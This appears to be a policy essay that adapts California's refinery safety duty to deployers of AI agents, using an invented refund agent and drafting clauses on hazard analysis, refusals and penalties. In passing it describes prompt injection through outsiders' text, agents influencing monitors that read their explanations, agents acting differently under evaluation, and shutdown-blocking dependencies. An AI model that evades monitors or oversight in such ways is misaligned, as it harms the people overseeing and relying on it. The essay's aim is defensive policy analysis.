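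It is harder to decide whether the cap is worth its cost. Suppose 6,000 of the daily requests are for more than $50. If employees have to handle these at three minutes each and $25 an hour, the cap costs $7,500 a day in wages, which is more than the $6,000 the company was losing before. A rule that barred the company from rejecting the cap because of cost alone would make it spend more on any ordinary day than the cap could save.

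A rule like that would make little sense here, because the company pays for both the cap and the wrong refunds, and it can be trusted to protect its own money. When a refinery refuses a redesign, much of the harm falls on workers and neighbours, who get none of the savings. So the case for putting a control's rank ahead of its cost is much stronger for an agent that approves medical treatment or controls machinery than for one that pays small refunds.

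Even for the refund agent, the ranking is useful because it leads the company to look for better versions of the high-ranked measure. A cap of $200 would send far fewer customers to an employee and would still limit the 1,000-refund attack to $200,000. The company could also send refunds only to the card that paid for the order. Attackers who never bought anything then couldn't collect a refund, and most honest customers would notice no difference.

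The refiners' objection that a high-ranking measure can add danger elsewhere could also apply to the refund agent. If the cap created a long queue for human help, customers who urgently needed their money might wait for weeks. But the monitor would also delay about 200 honest customers a day if it wrongly stopped 1 percent of requests. A fair comparison has to count the delays caused by each measure and the losses on a bad day, and the figure of $600 a day leaves out both.

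### When the hazard is the useful part

A refinery can replace hydrofluoric acid with another catalyst and still make gasoline. Deployers often lack that option, because they bought the agent for the same capabilities that make it dangerous. In a post about its web browser, OpenAI acknowledges that the generality that makes browser agents useful also broadens the risks. An agent that can do most of what its user can do online might forward a private email or send money if someone misleads it.

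David C describes a simple rule that would remove much of this danger. When a model processes text from an outsider, its privileges drop to the outsider's. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do, so hidden instructions in the email would gain the stranger nothing. But the agent could not look up its owner's calendar to answer the email. The news site The Record reports that David C found a solution on social media, and that its author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

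A strict version of California's ranking could also prohibit most AI agents, because it would require companies to eliminate hazards as far as possible. A refinery team can dismiss "stop refining oil" as infeasible, but people used to do almost every task that companies now give to agents, and could usually do it again, so "do the task without AI" would nearly always be feasible. The Australian Signals Directorate does not go that far, but it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

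Describing the hazard more precisely avoids some of this difficulty. Deployers can eliminate the hazard "the agent can pay customers" only by removing the agent's ability to pay them. But if they describe the hazard as "the agent can send money to someone who never bought anything", they can eliminate it by restricting refunds to the original card, and the agent can still issue refunds. Deployers could abuse this by describing each hazard so narrowly that an easy measure removes it, so a team would also have to list the broader hazard and consider what remains of it.

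Higher-ranked controls are easier to apply to AI than to an old refinery. Hazards are usually easier to eliminate at the design stage, as Southern Utah University's *Hierarchy of Controls* notes, and many companies are still designing their first agents. Even after an agent is built, removing a permission is usually much less work than replacing a pipe.

### Behaviour that is hard to predict

Engineers have tables showing roughly how fast carbon steel corrodes at a given temperature and sulfur content, but deployers have no comparable table for a language model. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an agent may act differently on identical prompts, partly because a model's output is somewhat random and partly because the surrounding information changes. Agents may also behave differently during evaluation. AI agents took several unauthorised actions in 2026. GovTech Review's *ASD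 says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes one that the agent could not reverse.

The invented agent's 0.2 percent error rate therefore measures only how it behaved with past customers. The rate may change when the developer updates the model or the company starts selling a new product, and it may change most when someone deliberately tries to make the agent fail. The same is true of the monitor's 90 percent. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on 2025 models from seven companies. Newer models may resist better. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to eventually resist manipulation better than a human worker does, but it still recommends limits on what a misled agent can do.

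Adding monitors helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. If two monitors each catch 90 percent of wrong refunds and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 1 percent, and the daily loss falls from $600 to $60. If both are language models reading the same misleading message, they may miss the same refunds, and the loss could stay near $600. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* also lists as hazardous any monitoring tool that the monitored system can influence. An agent can more easily influence a monitor that reads its explanation of a refund than one that compares the refund with the delivery record.

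Agents also leave less time for people to step in. The refund agent would process about 2,100 requests in the two and a half hours between the leak and the fire at Richmond. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* identifies this speed as a hazard in its own right, because the system can act faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene.

This uncertainty strengthens the case for the higher-ranked controls. A deployer can know what its payment system will allow even when it cannot predict what the model will do. It should be cautious about any estimate of how well an active safeguard works, especially if the estimate was made before attackers had a reason to defeat the safeguard.

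### Removed capabilities that come back

Under the refinery rule, an inherently safer change must be permanent and inseparable from the process. Few changes to an AI system meet that standard. Developers can use machine unlearning, a kind of further training, to try to remove a dangerous ability from a finished model. Ziosi and colleagues report that current methods suppress such abilities in most situations, but that determined users can restore them through prompts or further training. Unlearning is therefore closer to an added safeguard than to an inherently safer change.

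The effects of filtering the training data may last longer. The same researchers describe emerging evidence that models can robustly lack knowledge of complex scientific subjects if developers leave it out of the training data. Simpler tendencies, such as producing abusive text, are harder to remove this way. The ability to approve bad refunds is probably also hard to remove, because it needs no special knowledge that a developer could leave out.

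Deployers have more control over a model's access than over its abilities. An agent without a connection to the payment system cannot pay refunds, however capable it is. But an administrator can restore a permission in a few minutes, perhaps to clear a backlog before a holiday, while a refinery cannot reinstall carbon steel overnight. Whether a permission stays withheld therefore depends on a procedure for approving changes, and procedures rank lowest among the controls. A company can make the restriction more durable by never building the connection, so that adding it would take weeks of work and a decision that several people would notice.

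Access can also return without anyone deciding to restore it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a company that gave a procurement agent broad access to reduce friction and reviewed its permissions only when it was first deployed. Other agents came to trust it, and an attacker who took over a minor tool connected to it could then approve payments. An agent might also cause the same harm another way. If the refund agent cannot pay but can issue discount codes, a persuasive customer may get a code worth as much as the refund. The team has to look for every route to the harm, much as a refinery has to look beyond the unit where it expects a leak.

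A deployer can lose the option of doing without AI. After the refund agent has run for two years, the company may have dismissed the employees who handled refunds and let their training materials go out of date. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists dependencies that prevent a safe shutdown as one of eight hazardous conditions. A first order measure that was easy before launch might then take months to carry out, so a deployer that wants to keep it available has to retain some people who can still do the work.

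## What an equivalent duty would require of an AI deployer

The EU's AI Act and Colorado's new AI law both regulate deployers, but unlike the refinery rule, neither requires them to carry out a safety recommendation or justify the refusal in writing. The indented clauses below are original drafts of such a duty, not quotations from any law.

In the refund example so far, the company has paid for its agent's mistakes. Suppose instead that it runs an online marketplace and takes each refund out of the account of the seller who supplied the goods. The 40 wrong refunds a day now cost sellers about $2.2 million a year, while the company keeps what it saves on staff, much as a refinery keeps what it saves by refusing a redesign.

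### What deployers must do at present

The AI Act's main duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that employers use in hiring or that serve as safety parts in regulated products. Under the Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system or has it developed. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Providers then add controls for the risks they cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and sometimes training.

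That order resembles California's ranking, and "technically feasible" does not mention cost. But Article 9 also calls for an "appropriate balance" between measures and allows remaining risks that are "judged to be acceptable". It is unclear whether a provider must further reduce a risk it already considers acceptable.

Deployers have lighter duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend it if they have reason to believe it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. These duties don't require a deployer to consider whether a system with fewer powers would be safer.

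Some deployers, including public bodies and companies that use AI to assess credit, must also study the effects on people's rights before first use. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 27 AI Act Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, they must describe the risks, the human oversight and what they will do if something goes wrong, then report the results to the regulator. They do not have to adopt a safer design, even if they find one during the study.

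None of these three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have gone further by requiring deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess their systems every year. The state repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect, and Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists all three duties among those the repeal removed.

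The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about people in seven areas, including jobs, housing, lending and health care. Deployers must give notice of the tool and explain an adverse decision within 30 days. They must also let people correct wrong data and must offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". A deployer could probably refuse a review because of its cost, the one reason California's refinery rule does not accept by itself.

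The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado adopted detailed rules in November 2026, but a court order in a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI still bars the attorney general from enforcing the law, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

Connecticut has a narrower duty. Since 1 October 2026, employers there have had to disclose in mass layoff notices whether AI was involved (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Colorado and other states also regulate the use of AI.

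| Law | Who must comply | What they must do | What the refinery duty would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Providers | Reduce risks by design as far as technically feasible | A duty on deployers, written grounds for refusal and a ban on refusing because of cost alone |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers | Follow instructions, oversee, monitor and suspend | A search for safer options and a duty to adopt them |
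| AI Act, Article 27 | Some deployers | Study the effects on rights and notify the regulator | A duty to act on the study |
| Colorado | Deployers in seven areas, and their developers | Give notice, explain, correct data and offer human review | A hazard analysis, ranked controls and a duty to adopt them |
| Connecticut's layoff notices | Employers | Disclose whether AI was involved | Any duty about how the system operates |

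Most of these laws would probably not cover the marketplace's refund agent. The amended AI Act does not treat a system as a safety component if its only purpose is service efficiency or automation, and refunds are not among the Act's listed high-risk uses. Colorado's seven areas do not include shopping. Connecticut's duty would apply only if the company dismissed its refund staff in a large layoff.

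### Which deployments to cover

> This duty applies to an AI system that can act, or materially influence a decision, in a way that could cause death, serious injury, or the loss of a person's job, home, medical care or public benefits. It also applies if a single event could cost people outside the organisation more than $100,000 that the deployer has not agreed to repay.

Like the refinery rule's test for a major incident, the draft's test depends on how bad the harm could be, not how likely it is. The refund agent qualifies because the attack described earlier would take $500,000 from sellers in a day. The $100,000 threshold is a judgement, and a legislature could reasonably choose another figure.

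A business lobby would probably prefer a list of uses, as in Colorado. A company knows whether it is making a lending decision, but its engineers may honestly disagree about whether an agent could injure someone. However, Colorado's law concerns decisions about individuals, so it would miss an agent that opens the gates of a dam.

A deployer could also avoid a test based on harm by deciding that its system is harmless. To discourage this, the duty could require the deployer to explain briefly in writing any decision that an agent falls outside it. Similarly, under the text published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, a refinery may skip the damage review for a process where nothing can degrade the equipment, but it must document how it reached that conclusion.

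### When the team must look again

The deployer must complete an analysis before first use, before it gives the system a new permission, tool or group of users, and within 30 days of an incident that caused or nearly caused serious harm. When the model changes, the deployer must repeat its tests before relying on the new version and complete a new analysis if the results are worse. It must review the whole deployment at least once a year.

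These triggers follow the refinery rule, which requires an analysis for new processes, major changes and major incidents. The draft emphasizes permissions because a refund agent with access to sellers' bank details is a different hazard from one without it, even if the model is the same.

Colorado's law usefully defines a "material update" as one that the developer knows, or should know, is likely to materially affect the tool's outputs or performance in its intended use. Developers must notify deployers of such updates, but only "within a reasonable time", which could be after the new version is running. An AI duty would work better if developers had to notify deployers before an update takes effect, or let them stay on the old version while testing the new one.

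Developers may update a model several times a year, and a company with 50 agents could be analysing them constantly, so the draft calls only for repeat tests after most updates. The need to retest also gives deployers a reason to choose high-ranking controls. A $200 limit in the payment system works the same way whichever model is running, so the team can check it in minutes. A company that relies on a monitor trained to spot the old model's mistakes has to measure the monitor's performance again.

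A refinery's five-year review cycle would be far too slow for AI deployers. A deployer might truthfully report in January that no supplier offers a payment tool with separate limits for each seller, and three suppliers might offer one by June. The duty would therefore need shorter review intervals and an expiry date for refusals. The pace of change is a weak argument against having the duty, because a deployer can usually adopt a new option without waiting years for a shutdown.

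### Who sits on the team

> The team must include someone who knows what the system can access, someone who does or recently did the work, someone trained in the method of analysis, and a representative of the outsiders whom the system could harm. Employees choose the worker, through their union if they have one. Any member may make a recommendation, and management must answer it. The deployer may not dismiss, demote or reduce the pay of a member because of a recommendation.

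A refinery's team needs expertise in engineering and operations, and at least one operator who works on the process. The draft adds an outsider because office workers are often not the people at risk. For the refund agent, the outsider could be a seller or someone from a sellers' association.

Current law gives workers much less. Article 26 requires an employer to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, but it does not require the employer to include them in any study. Colorado's law requires human reviewers to have training and the authority to override a decision. It does not involve workers in deciding what the tool may do.

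Suppose a refund clerk on the team wants to take away the agent's power to pay, and the other members know that the head of operations has promised savings from automation. Under the refinery rule, the clerk's proposal advances only if the team adopts it. Under the draft, the clerk can send it to management without the team's support. If the clerk loses the job within a year of doing so, the company should have to prove it had another reason.

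The deployer should also not tie a team member's bonus to savings from the agent. California deals with this pressure indirectly. It requires refineries to assess whether their incentive schemes discourage workers from reporting hazards.

Giving each member this power could produce many weak or self-interested recommendations. A clerk might recommend restricting the agent mainly to protect refund jobs. Management can still refuse a recommendation that rests on a factual error or is unrelated to serious harm, and other members can comment on it. A self-interested recommendation can still be correct, so management should respond to its analysis whatever the clerk's motive.

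The lack of established worker representatives is harder to fix. California's refinery workers have a union that knows the industry, and the refinery rule lets the operator in charge of a unit shut it down over a safety hazard. A duty for deployers can copy that authority by naming an employee who may suspend the agent at once. But it cannot quickly create an independent organisation of refund clerks, and some deployers will have dismissed everyone who did the work. Those deployers could give the worker's place on the team to an outside expert, but the team would still know less about daily practice than a refinery's does. This counts partly against the duty, because the analysis will be weaker in many workplaces however well the clause is worded.

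### What the team must search for

> The team must consider measures described in the developer's documentation, in official guidance on similar systems, and in public reports, if another organisation has used the reported measure for at least three months in a similar task. The team may stop searching when it has checked the sources on the regulator's current list.

California makes refinery teams look for measures "achieved in practice", and refiners complained in court that they could not tell when a team had searched enough. A deployer could make a stronger version of this complaint, because people publish so much about AI. With the regulator's list, the team would know when to stop searching. The three-month minimum would exclude most advertising, since a supplier's claim that a product can control an agent is not a report that anyone has used it successfully.

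Colorado's law already requires developers to give deployers some of the information they would need, including a tool's known limitations and risks, when not to use it, and how to monitor it. Article 9 similarly requires providers in the EU to pass on information. But neither law requires a deployer to compare that advice with what other organisations do.

One objection is that attackers would read the same reports, which is a good reason not to publish how a monitor detects fraud. The objection is much weaker for the highest-ranking measures, because a fraudster who knows that refunds go only to the original card still cannot send the money anywhere else.

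The search could work better for AI than for refineries. A refinery's best solution may depend on its own layout and crude oil, while thousands of companies may connect similar models to the same few payment systems. Once one company publishes a workable limit, the others will find it hard to call that limit technically impossible.

### When management may refuse

> The deployer must carry out each recommendation unless it shows in writing that the analysis contains a material factual error, or that the measure is irrelevant to serious harm, is infeasible, or would cause more serious harm overall than a lower-ranked alternative, assuming reasonable safeguards on both. Cost may count toward infeasibility only if the deployer also has another reason and would have accepted the measure without that reason. A refusal lapses after six months.

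Most of this duty comes from the refinery rule. The ground about greater overall harm addresses the refiners' complaint that a fixed order of controls could make a plant more dangerous. The sentence on cost fills a gap in California's rule, which does not explain how strong a second reason, besides cost, has to be.

Suppose the marketplace's team recommends taking away the agent's power to pay. Ordinary software would use the tracking record to handle the third of requests that concern late parcels. Employees would decide the other 13,300 or so a day. At two minutes per request and $25 an hour, their work would cost about $4 million a year.

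Management refuses, writing that the extra staff would cost $4 million a year and prevent at most $2.2 million in wrong refunds. The refusal fails because the comparison shows only that the measure may be poor value, which is not a permitted ground.

Management might also object that it cannot find 56 people to cover each day's work. If it could find them by paying more, the objection is still about cost. If hiring them would take five months, management has a reason to finish later, not to refuse. The objection that customers would wait a few hours longer would help only if management would have paid the $4 million had there been no added wait.

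A refusal along these lines could pass:

> We reject the recommendation that employees decide all remaining refunds, because it would cause sellers more harm. For 30 days we gave employees and the agent 12,000 similar requests each, all for $200 or less. Employees wrongly paid 48 and the agent wrongly paid 24. Employees who had four minutes per request instead of two made just as many errors. At 13,300 requests a day, employees would make about 27 more wrong payments daily than the agent. Wrong payments average $100, so sellers would lose about $970,000 more a year. We will use ordinary software for late parcels. Employees will decide the few requests above $200, and the payment system will limit the agent to $200 per order and send money only to the original card. We will reopen this decision after any attack that costs sellers more than $100,000, and repeat the trial within six months.

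This version gives evidence that the higher-ranked measure would do more harm, and management keeps the strongest limits that would not. Without the four-minute test, an inspector could reply that employees would do better if the company paid for more of their time. The difference in errors is also hard to attribute to luck, because if employees and the agent were equally accurate, a gap that wide would appear less than once in 100 trials.

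An inspector could still challenge the refusal. The trial measured honest mistakes and ordinary fraud, but an attacker who found a trick that worked on the agent could repeat it many times in a day. Under the $200 limit, 1,000 refunds would cost sellers up to $200,000, so about five attacks of that size a year would cancel the agent's advantage. The inspector might also object that the employees were new and would improve with practice. A good reply would need data the company does not have yet, which is another reason for the refusal to expire.

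The case against restricting cost arguments is strong here, because the company would have to spend $4 million to save sellers $2.2 million unless it could prove something like the result of that trial. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* made a similar criticism of the European Commission's original proposal, calling its requirement that providers reduce risks "as far as possible" unworkable, partly because the requirement left no room for cost and was too indeterminate.

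Under the draft, the duty no longer applies to losses of money if the marketplace agrees to repay sellers for every wrong refund. In an ordinary year, this costs the marketplace $2.2 million instead of $4 million, and the sellers lose nothing. The marketplace then has its own financial reason to improve the agent.

A hospital that used an agent to approve treatment could not escape the duty by promising to repay any harm, because nobody can repay a death. It would have a health reason to keep the agent if replacing it with nurses would make patients wait dangerously long, but it would have to hire the nurses if their wages were the only obstacle. Some people will think this too strict, since hospitals have limited budgets and the same money might save more lives elsewhere. A hospital could count those other lives as a health reason if it could show where the money would otherwise go. The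 objection is still a good reason not to extend the duty to minor harms.

### Deadlines and interim limits

After accepting a recommendation, the deployer must restrict permissions within seven days, change software within 90 days, and finish work that needs new staff or a new supplier within six months. Until then, it must use the highest-ranked limit it can apply immediately. It may extend a deadline once, by up to six months, but not because of cost alone. If the work is still unfinished, it must switch off the function that creates the hazard.

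A refinery may have 30 months, or until its next planned shutdown, to make a change, but most changes to an agent take far less time. The draft also closes two gaps in the California rule, which does not specify the rank of interim safeguards and sets no final deadline for work that management has postponed.

If the marketplace had accepted its team's recommendation, it would have six months to hire refund staff. In the meantime, the marketplace could not rely on a monitor alone, because it could set a $200 limit within the first week.

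The closest existing rules work differently. When a deployer has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk, Article 26 requires it to suspend the system and to inform the regulator and the provider or distributor "without undue delay". It sets no timetable for making the system safer. Colorado gives a company 60 days after a notice from the attorney general to correct a violation, if it can be corrected. This correction period will no longer be available after 2030, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

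Businesses would object to deadlines this short. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, calls some provisions of Colorado's draft rules "operationally infeasible". It asks for at least 12 months before the duties begin, a grace period, or staged dates. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this promise does not bind anyone later.

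Companies need dates they can plan around. A new law could give existing deployments a year to complete their first analysis, starting with those that could kill or injure people. The short deadlines would apply only after management had accepted a recommendation, when it would already know what the work involved. Switching off an agent can be dangerous if a hospital or power plant depends on it, so the team should plan for that before the final date.

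### Records and the regulator's access

The deployer must keep each analysis, comment and refusal, with the model version and permissions in use at the time, until five years after it retires the system. In the analysis, the team must explain why it did not recommend each measure it listed but left out of its recommendations. The deployer must send each refusal to the regulator within 30 days, and any other record on request.

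Refineries keep their hazard reports for the life of the process, but they send a refusal to Cal/OSHA only if the agency asks. A regulator with thousands of companies to supervise would not know whom to ask, so the draft requires deployers to file their refusals without being asked. It also requires teams to explain why they left options out, since a timid team could otherwise avoid refusals by omitting any option that might be refused.

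European deployers will have to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, so the evidence of how an agent behaved might be gone if someone questions a refusal after a year. Colorado requires deployers to keep records for three years after a decision, and these may include version numbers and lists of changes. Such records are more useful, because an inspector can learn little from an agent's past behaviour without knowing which model it was using.

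Deployers may worry that the files would reveal business secrets or help attackers. The regulator could keep the files confidential, but then outsiders could not check whether it was accepting weak refusals. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a short summary of each type of refusal, without the company's name.

The regulator also needs enough time to act. Cal/OSHA has six months to issue a citation, and a refinery could argue that the period starts when management refuses a safety measure. The amended AI Act gives the EU's AI Office five years, and for a continuing violation the period starts only when the violation ends. A deployer duty should copy that rule and specify that an unlawful refusal is a continuing violation for as long as the measure is missing.

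### The accountable manager and the penalty

A named senior manager who controls the deployment's budget must sign every refusal. If the deployer had no valid ground for refusing, it must pay a penalty of at least the amount it saved by refusing.

California makes the refinery manager responsible for compliance but does not specify who signs a refusal. Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those people might be able to stop an agent but lack the power to approve $4 million for staff.

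The size of the penalty matters because an unlawful refusal can be very profitable. According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026), Colorado's fines go up to $20,000 per violation. If the marketplace's refusal counted as one violation, the fine would be less than the marketplace saved in two days by refusing. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, European fines for breaking Article 26 can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That could easily exceed the savings, but regulators may be reluctant to impose the maximum for a single refusal.

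Under the draft, the marketplace would owe at least $4 million for each year that it refused without a valid ground. Management's refusal would usually contain the figure, so the regulator would not have to estimate how much harm the agent had caused.

Managers who have to sign refusals may discourage their teams from recommending anything expensive. The draft reduces this problem by letting any team member make a recommendation and by requiring reasons for omissions, but a manager can still let the team know which recommendations are welcome without writing anything down. A penalty for punishing a team member should therefore be separate from the penalty for an unlawful refusal.

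Companies should have a chance to correct some honest mistakes before enforcement begins. Colorado's 60-day notice would suit a company that forgot to record a model's version number. Colorado's attorney general doesn't have to offer the 60 days for knowing or repeated violations, and a similar exception should cover a manager who signs a refusal that gives no reason except cost.

### Deployers who cannot change the model

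A refinery can replace its own pipes, but most AI deployers rent a model that only its developer can alter. This difference matters less than it might seem for an agent, because the deployer still controls what the agent can do. The marketplace cannot make the model harder to deceive, but it can limit how much the agent may pay, restrict where the money goes or take away the power to pay.

Article 9 of the AI Act covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information, and Article 26 mostly tells deployers to follow instructions. If a deployer gives an agent more access than its task requires, and the instructions do not forbid it, neither article clearly requires anyone to choose the safer arrangement. A duty like California's would be most useful in these cases.

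Other hazards come from the model itself. Suppose a clinic uses a chatbot that sometimes gives dangerous advice about medicines. The clinic can keep the chatbot away from that subject, choose another model or stop using one, but it cannot correct the underlying fault. An additional clause could deal with this:

> If a recommended measure requires a change to the model, the deployer must ask the developer in writing to make it and check whether another available model already meets the need. The developer must reply within 30 days.

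A small clinic has little influence over a large developer, which might send every customer the same refusal. The request would still be useful if the regulator received a copy. If 200 clinics asked for the same change, the regulator would see that the model had a fault and could act against the developer under a rule like Article 9.

Contracts could also weaken the duty if a developer made its customers accept all liability. Colorado's new law addresses part of this problem by preventing contracts from shifting liability for a company's own breach of the state's discrimination law, and by having courts divide responsibility according to relative fault. A deployer duty could include both provisions.

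Deployers lack control over the model, so developers should have a companion duty. When the danger lies in what the model writes, this lack of control is a reason not to place the duty on deployers alone, because their only high-ranking option may be to avoid the model.

### Too many deployers to inspect

California had 11 refineries in the state's 2025 count. Nobody knows how many organisations a duty on AI deployers would cover, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce alone represents more than three million businesses. If one in 300 of them had a covered deployment, the duty would apply to more than 10,000 deployers.

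A planned refinery inspection took Cal/OSHA about 525 hours in 2019. At that rate, inspecting 10,000 deployers once every five years would take 1.05 million hours a year, or about 656 full-time inspectors working 1,600 hours each. An AI inspection might be much shorter because there is no plant to walk through. If each inspection took 40 hours, the regulator would need 50 inspectors, five times as many as Cal/OSHA had for refineries in 2020.

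Requiring deployers to file their refusals with the regulator would help. If each deployer refused two recommendations and renewed both refusals every six months, the regulator would receive 40,000 documents a year. It would need 25 people to spend an hour reading each one. They could quickly spot refusals based only on cost, and software could sort the rest. The filings would not include recommendations that teams were too afraid to make, so the regulator would still need random inspections.

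Current laws divide this work in different ways. The EU's AI Office can accept binding commitments from a company, much as Cal/OSHA negotiated with Chevron, and can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. But it generally has exclusive authority only over deployers in the same corporate group as the provider, and national authorities supervise the rest. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and people cannot sue under it themselves.

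The strongest practical argument against a general duty is that there are so many deployers. Rewording the clauses can reduce the work, but if the regulator rarely checks compliance, the duty will mostly burden companies that would have behaved well anyway. The duty is easier to defend for hospitals, power plants and other places that inspectors already visit, where the harm could be severe and staff have experience with safety studies.

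Even there, nobody has estimated the cost. Crenshaw complained that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its much lighter rules would cost businesses. Deployers' estimates could vary even more than refiners' did before California adopted its rule, so a regulator would learn more from a trial than from asking for estimates. It could pay a few dozen hospitals and utilities to try the analysis, then record how long it took, what their teams recommended and what management refused.
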